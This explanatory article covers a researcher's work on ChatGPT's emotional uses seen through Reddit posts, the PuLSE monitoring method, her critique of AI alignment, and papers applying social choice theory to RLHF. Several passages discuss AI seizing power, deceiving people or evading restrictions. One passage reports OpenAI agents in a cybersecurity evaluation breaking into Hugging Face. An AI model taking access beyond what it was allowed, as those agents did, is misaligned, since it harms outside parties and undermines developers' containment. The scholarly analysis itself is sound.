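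They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learned 128 recurring features of the posts and described each post with up to four of them. A language model named the features, and the researchers set aside 42, including generic ones and those about images or product releases. The model then labelled which posts had each of the other 86. The team tracked the share of posts with each feature and fitted a line that could change slope only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. They called a change stable if it appeared in at least half of 100 random resamplings of the posts.

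Many of the trends suggest ChatGPT became an ordinary product. Programming fell from 5.0% of posts in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, and education fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. Among requests for help, those for general guidance or instructions on using ChatGPT fell from 61% to 26%, while complaints that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%.

Dai and colleagues interpreted these figures as changes in what users thought was worth posting about, which depends partly on novelty and strong feelings. People may post less about a use because it has become routine, so the figures do not mean that people stopped using ChatGPT to program or study.

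Posts about emotional uses, both therapy and companionship, began to increase faster around May 13, 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Only 364 posts were about both subjects.

| | Therapy or emotional support | Attachment or companionship |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 2,253 | 2,926 |
| Share of all posts in January 2023 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Later share of all posts | 3.0% in November 2025 | 3.8% at its peak in April 2025 |
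| Also described a positive personal effect* | 20% | 4.9% |
| Also complained of a recent decline in quality* | 1.0% | 6.6% |

*Excluding posts about both subjects.

The higher rate of complaints suggests that people who saw ChatGPT as a companion were more sensitive to changes in the model.

The timing does not prove that GPT-4o caused the rise, and the researchers did not claim it did. OpenAI also introduced a memory feature in April 2024 and released a more advanced voice mode in July. The method could not place a change between two releases, so a rise that began a few weeks before GPT-4o could still have appeared to start with it.

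Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and white, and better educated than the general population. Dai and colleagues called them a highly imperfect proxy for ChatGPT's users, but thought their posts valuable because outsiders lack OpenAI's usage data. About half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time, and only 32 users had more than 50 posts, so a small group of enthusiasts did not account for most of the activity. Posts from an unrepresentative forum are poor evidence of how many people use ChatGPT for therapy, but better evidence of change over time, as long as the kind of people who post stays roughly the same.

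In September 2025, OpenAI's economics team reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. The previous month, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which angered many users. Dai and her co-authors found 1,332 posts from the week after the release that complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement.

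The two percentages are compatible because one is a share of messages and the other a share of complaints during a week of upheaval. Someone might send ChatGPT dozens of messages about work and only a few about their marriage, but care far more about the few. Dai and colleagues concluded that frequency alone does not show the impact of a use.

### Detecting the change as it happened

The researchers also wanted to know whether anyone could have noticed the emotional trend sooner, so they designed a monitoring method called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation). It uses the betting test in two ways. One test checks whether the current features still describe new posts well. When they don't, the method learns new features from all the posts so far, which happened three times in the study. The other test checks whether a feature someone has chosen to watch has grown by more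 than 5% from its past level.

On the day GPT-4o came out, they started a test for posts about relying on AI as a therapist or confidant, using features learned in April 2024. The test raised an alert on October 20, 2024 when it tracked only this feature, and on October 29 when it tracked two others as well.

Dai and colleagues ran this test in hindsight, when they already knew the subject would matter, but their results partly answer that objection. A feature about using ChatGPT as a therapist had appeared in the first set, from March 2023, so an observer could have chosen to follow the subject. Even with a threshold strict enough for watching all 64 features at once, the alert would have come in mid-December 2024. But someone would still have had to recognise that the alert mattered. Posts thanking ChatGPT could also have triggered an alert in October, and the researchers doubted that anyone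 would have seen this as a social concern. Detection also depended on good features, since the therapy test never raised an alert with the March 2023 set.

An alert in October 2024 would have given the public early evidence, but OpenAI was already aware of the risk. In August 2024, it had discussed emotional reliance in its system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, and noted language that might show users forming a bond with the model. A year later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been tracking such uses "for the past year or so". The paper's abstract says the detection came months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem, which is accurate only if the system card counts as a warning about a possible effect and not as an acknowledgement of a real one. The researchers made no claim about what OpenAI knew internally or should have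 done. They set up a public website with daily updates so that people can judge later alerts without the benefit of hindsight.

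## Reboot and her arguments about AI alignment

Dai published her best-known argument about AI in Reboot, which she had helped start three years earlier. Reboot began during the first pandemic lockdown, when she and Sun were taking university classes on Zoom and wanted an excuse to talk to their favourite authors. Sun published the first post on April 8, 2020. She recalled in Reboot's first-anniversary letter (2021) that the newsletter did little at first except link to tickets for these conversations. Within a year, Reboot had hosted 19 author events, published 11 guest essays and run an eight-week fellowship for undergraduates.

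### The newsletter, the magazine and Dai's roles

Reboot now publishes essays and interviews every week and holds events. Its print magazine, Kernel, first came out in 2021. Reboot describes Kernel as biannual on its about page, but new issues have appeared about once a year. Volunteers run Reboot as a fiscally sponsored nonprofit, meaning it operates under the legal status of an established nonprofit. Its funders have included the Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and Emergent Ventures. Reboot introduced paid subscriptions when it launched Kernel, mainly to pay contributors. By 2025 it was paying $750 for a newsletter essay, more than double its previous rate.

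Reboot's 2022 team list names Dai as editor-in-chief of the newsletter and managing editor of Kernel. Sun took over the newsletter temporarily when Dai began her PhD. By the summer of 2023, Dai had also served as Kernel's editor-in-chief. Reboot's about page lists her and Sun as co-editors-in-chief, but it is out of date and still includes two editors who left in 2024. Dai was on Reboot's 2024 editorial board, and Sun thanked her the next year for her input on a new mission statement. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Sujin Kuppermann signed *KERNEL SEASON IS HERE* as editor-in-chief of Kernel's sixth issue and thanked a core team of four others, who did not include Dai. She may still edit the newsletter, but her title in late 2026 is uncertain.

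When Reboot introduced its board in 2023, Dai told potential contributors that she was curious how the culture of an intellectual community shapes the work it produces. She invited personal essays, especially ones reflecting on the writer's past work. She also encouraged academics to send opinion pieces based on their research, including the "hot takes" they could not put in a peer-reviewed paper.

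In July 2025, Sun announced that Reboot would be a publication "by and for technologists". It had previously promoted "techno-optimism", by which she meant confidence that people can shape technology to serve their own goals. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had since popularised a version that, in Sun's account, treated anyone who got in the way of acceleration and profit as an enemy, and Reboot's editors were tired of explaining the difference. Reboot now defines a technologist as anyone who actively shapes technology towards their goals, including artists who work with traffic cameras. Sun called the new mission more of a clarification than a shift, and Reboot had used almost the same phrase in 2022 and 2024.

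### The Artificiality of Alignment

In her October 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Dai asked whether the work that OpenAI and Anthropic called alignment was likely to prevent the disasters that people in AI safety feared, including human extinction. The essay was the kind of opinion piece she had asked other academics to write.

Dai first argued that a company's goals differ from those of its employees. She did not believe most people at OpenAI were there just to get rich, but both companies had to sell products, and RLHF was almost exactly suited to improving those products. She compared it to the focus groups that companies have long used in product design and marketing.

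Dai also criticised how researchers had defined the problem. In 2018, Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's alignment team, had described "intent alignment" as an AI trying to do what a human wants it to do. This definition makes the problem easier to work on, but it assumes that the person's intention is clear and uncontested. It also offers no protection if the intention is bad.

Dai thought that helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty were reasonable aims for a product, but asked whose values they reflected. She argued that it was easier for the companies to take a rough average of how people understood these aims than to deal with disagreement. She acknowledged that Anthropic had published Claude's principles and that OpenAI was looking for ways to involve the public. She added that OpenAI had lobbied for weaker regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement.

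She next objected that preference training teaches a chatbot to sound good, which is different from being good. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they described "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, diligent and frustrated by their parents' high expectations. A chatbot that has learned to avoid racial slurs may still rely on stereotypes. Dai noticed a similar concern with appearances in one of Claude's principles, which favoured responses implying that the assistant wanted only the good of humanity.

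In the last step of her argument, Dai wrote that catastrophe stories in which AI seizes power or deceives people leave out a necessary condition: people must first decide to trust algorithms with important decisions, or give them direct access to resources such as the power grid. She thought dramatic warnings made this more likely, because a system that sounds powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds capable enough to run a business or set policy.

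Dai considered alignment research difficult and worth pursuing, and she did not ask the companies to stop. She accepted that its methods might help with some concrete harms, and that the companies might both sell products and prevent disaster. She noted that many people who worried about extinction shared her doubts about the companies. She wanted the debate to draw more on research into how algorithms already affect criminal justice and healthcare, and to depend less on people who would profit from widespread use of AI.

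### Replies and a later test

A post on Doug Belshaw's website, *AIs and alignment with human values*, praised the essay, particularly its last step. The post compared people who fear AI to cryptocurrency enthusiasts who imagined a world with everything on a blockchain. The comparison is unfair, because people who warn against giving machines control are not advocating it. Dai herself claimed that such warnings could encourage it anyway. She gave no evidence for how strong this effect was, and warnings may also make people more careful.

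A commenter on Dai's essay was more pessimistic than she was, arguing that alignment cannot be solved while more than one person wants power, because people will use AI to pursue conflicting aims. The commenter thought people could at most reduce the risk.

People in AI safety also worried about products. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called ChatGPT the most successful AI product so far and the one with the biggest effect on investment. If RLHF helped make that success possible, it may have sped up the development of dangerous systems. This is a more serious charge than Dai's complaint that alignment work often turned into product development.

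But a method can be useful for both products and safety. Many proposals for supervising more capable systems also depend on human judgement. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which has the better case. Researchers can hardly test such a proposal until they know how to train models on people's judgements, so early work on RLHF had a purpose beyond improving chatbots. Dai's criticism is stronger against relying on RLHF alone, because a judge who cannot spot a mistake may reward it.

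The question of whose values to use would also come second for many alignment researchers. They worry that developers may be unable to make a very capable system reliably pursue anyone's aims, in which case the choice of values would hardly matter. That order of priorities is reasonable for future systems but less helpful for chatbots that people already use, since their developers have to choose some values now.

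The claim about catastrophe is the most vulnerable part of the essay, because an AI system might take access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dai's condition was partly met, since people at OpenAI had decided to run the agents. But Hugging Face had not handed any decisions to them, and the break-in did not require a society that trusts algorithms. Although the break-in was far from a catastrophe, it suggests that people cannot protect themselves just by refusing to rely on AI, because they also depend on how well developers contain their systems.

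### Combining people's values

Dai mentioned social choice theory only briefly in the essay. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) examined how far the theory's ideas about voting apply to preference training.

In a typical election, each voter can rank every candidate on a fixed list. In RLHF, each judge compares a few of the endless possible responses, and the judges may not represent the public. RLHF also has to produce a rule that can score responses nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig divided the task into predicting what people would think of new responses and deciding what to do when people disagree. They argued that researchers had worked almost exclusively on prediction.

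They then adapted several conditions from voting theory. They described a prompt and its response as a list of features, a, and person i's preferences as a list of weights, θ_i. The person's score for the response is ⟨θ_i, a⟩, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. One condition, unanimity, requires that if everybody scores a above another response, b, by more than some margin ε, the overall rule must do so too.

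Another condition comes from the idea that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each of its rivals. In Dai and Fleisig's version, the rule must score a above b by more than ε whenever the average of ⟨θ_i, a − b⟩ is greater than ε. The minority's choice can come out ahead on an average, although they wrote that this condition captured majority preference. If 60 people prefer a by one point and 40 prefer b by two, b is ahead by 0.2 points on average.

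Using averages avoids the circle that Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings produced. But developers then need to know how strongly people feel, and a choice between two responses does not show this directly.

Dai and Fleisig also discussed distortion, a measure of how much worse a voting rule's choice could be than the best option, given what the votes leave out. Votes may not show, for example, that somebody who likes both long answers and answers without gender stereotypes cares much more about avoiding stereotypes. The paper offered definitions and possible approaches but did not prove which training methods would satisfy the definitions. Dai and Fleisig rejected the idea that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input unworkable, because the conditions a voting rule should meet depend on the decision.

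Vincent Conitzer and colleagues also argued for using social choice in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), with more emphasis on conditions related to voter behavior. The next month, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) added technical results to a mostly conceptual discussion.

### Who is responsible

In her essay, Dai treated relying on AI as a decision for which people remain responsible. In *Beyond Personhood* (2024), which she wrote alone, she compared two views of what makes something an agent and used political philosophy to argue that responsibility should not pass to the AI system.

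On the view Dai called mechanistic, an agent represents its surroundings, has goals and can act to achieve them. This definition comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who give a simple robot as an example. Dai accepted that a language model might qualify. But List and Pettit set three further conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes.

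Dai argued that language models often lack this control. A model can write that one action is better than another without being able to carry out either. It controls its own text, but this would make it responsible only for individual passages, and many harms come from broader patterns. There is also no obvious way to hold it accountable. Developers could retrain it, but they would still have to decide how it ought to behave.

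Her second view, which she called volitional, draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor. On this view, an agent has its own purposes and acts with a sense of what kind of person it wants to become. Taylor contrasted this with a payroll computer, whose purpose depends on its users. If someone ran the same program to calculate digits of pi, the computer would be calculating pi instead of payroll. Dai argued that AI systems also lack purposes of their own, even when developers train them to follow written moral principles, because people wrote the principles.

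She concluded that it was better to see AI as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build. RLHF turns many people's choices between individual responses into a general rule, although what someone likes personally may not be what they want for everybody. People who lose an election may still accept the result because they agreed to the procedure. Dai thought that such continuing consent would be much harder to achieve in AI development. She also suggested judging AI systems in particular jobs, because it is easier to say what makes a good therapist than what makes a good person.

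Dai wrote that research on power-seeking AI assumes volitional agency and makes a leap from greater capability to having purposes of one's own. But mechanistic agency is enough to make a system dangerous, because it may seek resources or evade restrictions to reach a goal that someone else gave it. Her point about control has also weakened as AI agents have begun to carry out actions as well as describe them. Her argument about accountability holds up better. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, retraining the agents would not have settled whether the people who ran them had taken enough care.

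### What comparisons leave out

Dai had argued in her essay that preference training could go wrong when people disagree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) showed that it can go wrong even when they agree. Eric Zhao was at Berkeley and Google Research, and Pranjal Awasthi was at Google Research. The three researchers' aim was closer to product development than to preventing extinction. Developers had made great progress by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, such as working code. The researchers asked whether comparisons between answers could bring similar progress on tasks that need human judgement, such as planning a trip.

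They imagined a model as a collection of strategies, with training determining which one it uses for each request. A model cannot recognise the best strategy for every request, so it has to use some strategies for many requests. The requests are then like voters and the strategies like candidates. In a simple case, the model must choose one strategy for three requests. The table shows how valuable each strategy's answers might be.

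| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Second request | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Third request | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Points from rankings | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Earlier researchers had shown that standard RLHF is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second. Strategy A gets the most points, although C is the most valuable. A better voting rule would not solve the problem, because rankings don't show how much each answer is worth. If C's answers were worth only 0.1 each, the rankings would be the same, but C would be the worst choice.

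Zhao and colleagues proved a general version for cases where there are far more possible requests than strategies. For any model and training method, there is some goal for which comparisons alone lead to a much worse result than the best one available. The ratio between the two grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited data and judges who make no mistakes. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how much developers lose in practice.

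People judge responses inconsistently, which can help developers. Under the usual formula for preference models, developers can infer how strongly people prefer a response from how often they choose it. But developers have to know that the formula is right. Suppose people instead choose a over b with probability u(a) / (u(a) + u(b)), where u is the value of each response. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 give 75%, but so do 0.09 and 0.03, so developers could not tell from the 75% whether the choice mattered a lot or very little.

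The researchers thought this problem helped to explain why RLHF had improved chatbots' manners more than their reasoning. Models that reason well often go back over their work. Like strategy C, this backtracking is useful across many problems but seems a waste of time on most of them. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, the researchers selected two correct answers, one of which included backtracking, and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to judge them. It preferred the more direct answer for a substantial majority of the questions.

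The experiment had no human judges and left out cases in which backtracking had corrected a wrong answer, where a judge would have good reason to prefer the backtracking. It is therefore evidence of a bias against visible caution, but not of how much that bias would harm a model overall.

A little extra information could greatly reduce the problem. In the table's example, a judge could show whether one of C's answers was worth 0.9 or 0.1 by scoring it. Zhao and colleagues cited an earlier result from voting theory that the number of scores needs to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies to keep the loss within a fixed factor. Judges could also flag especially poor answers or say how much better one answer is than another. The scores would still have to reflect what people value, and the researchers left open how to design feedback that does this.
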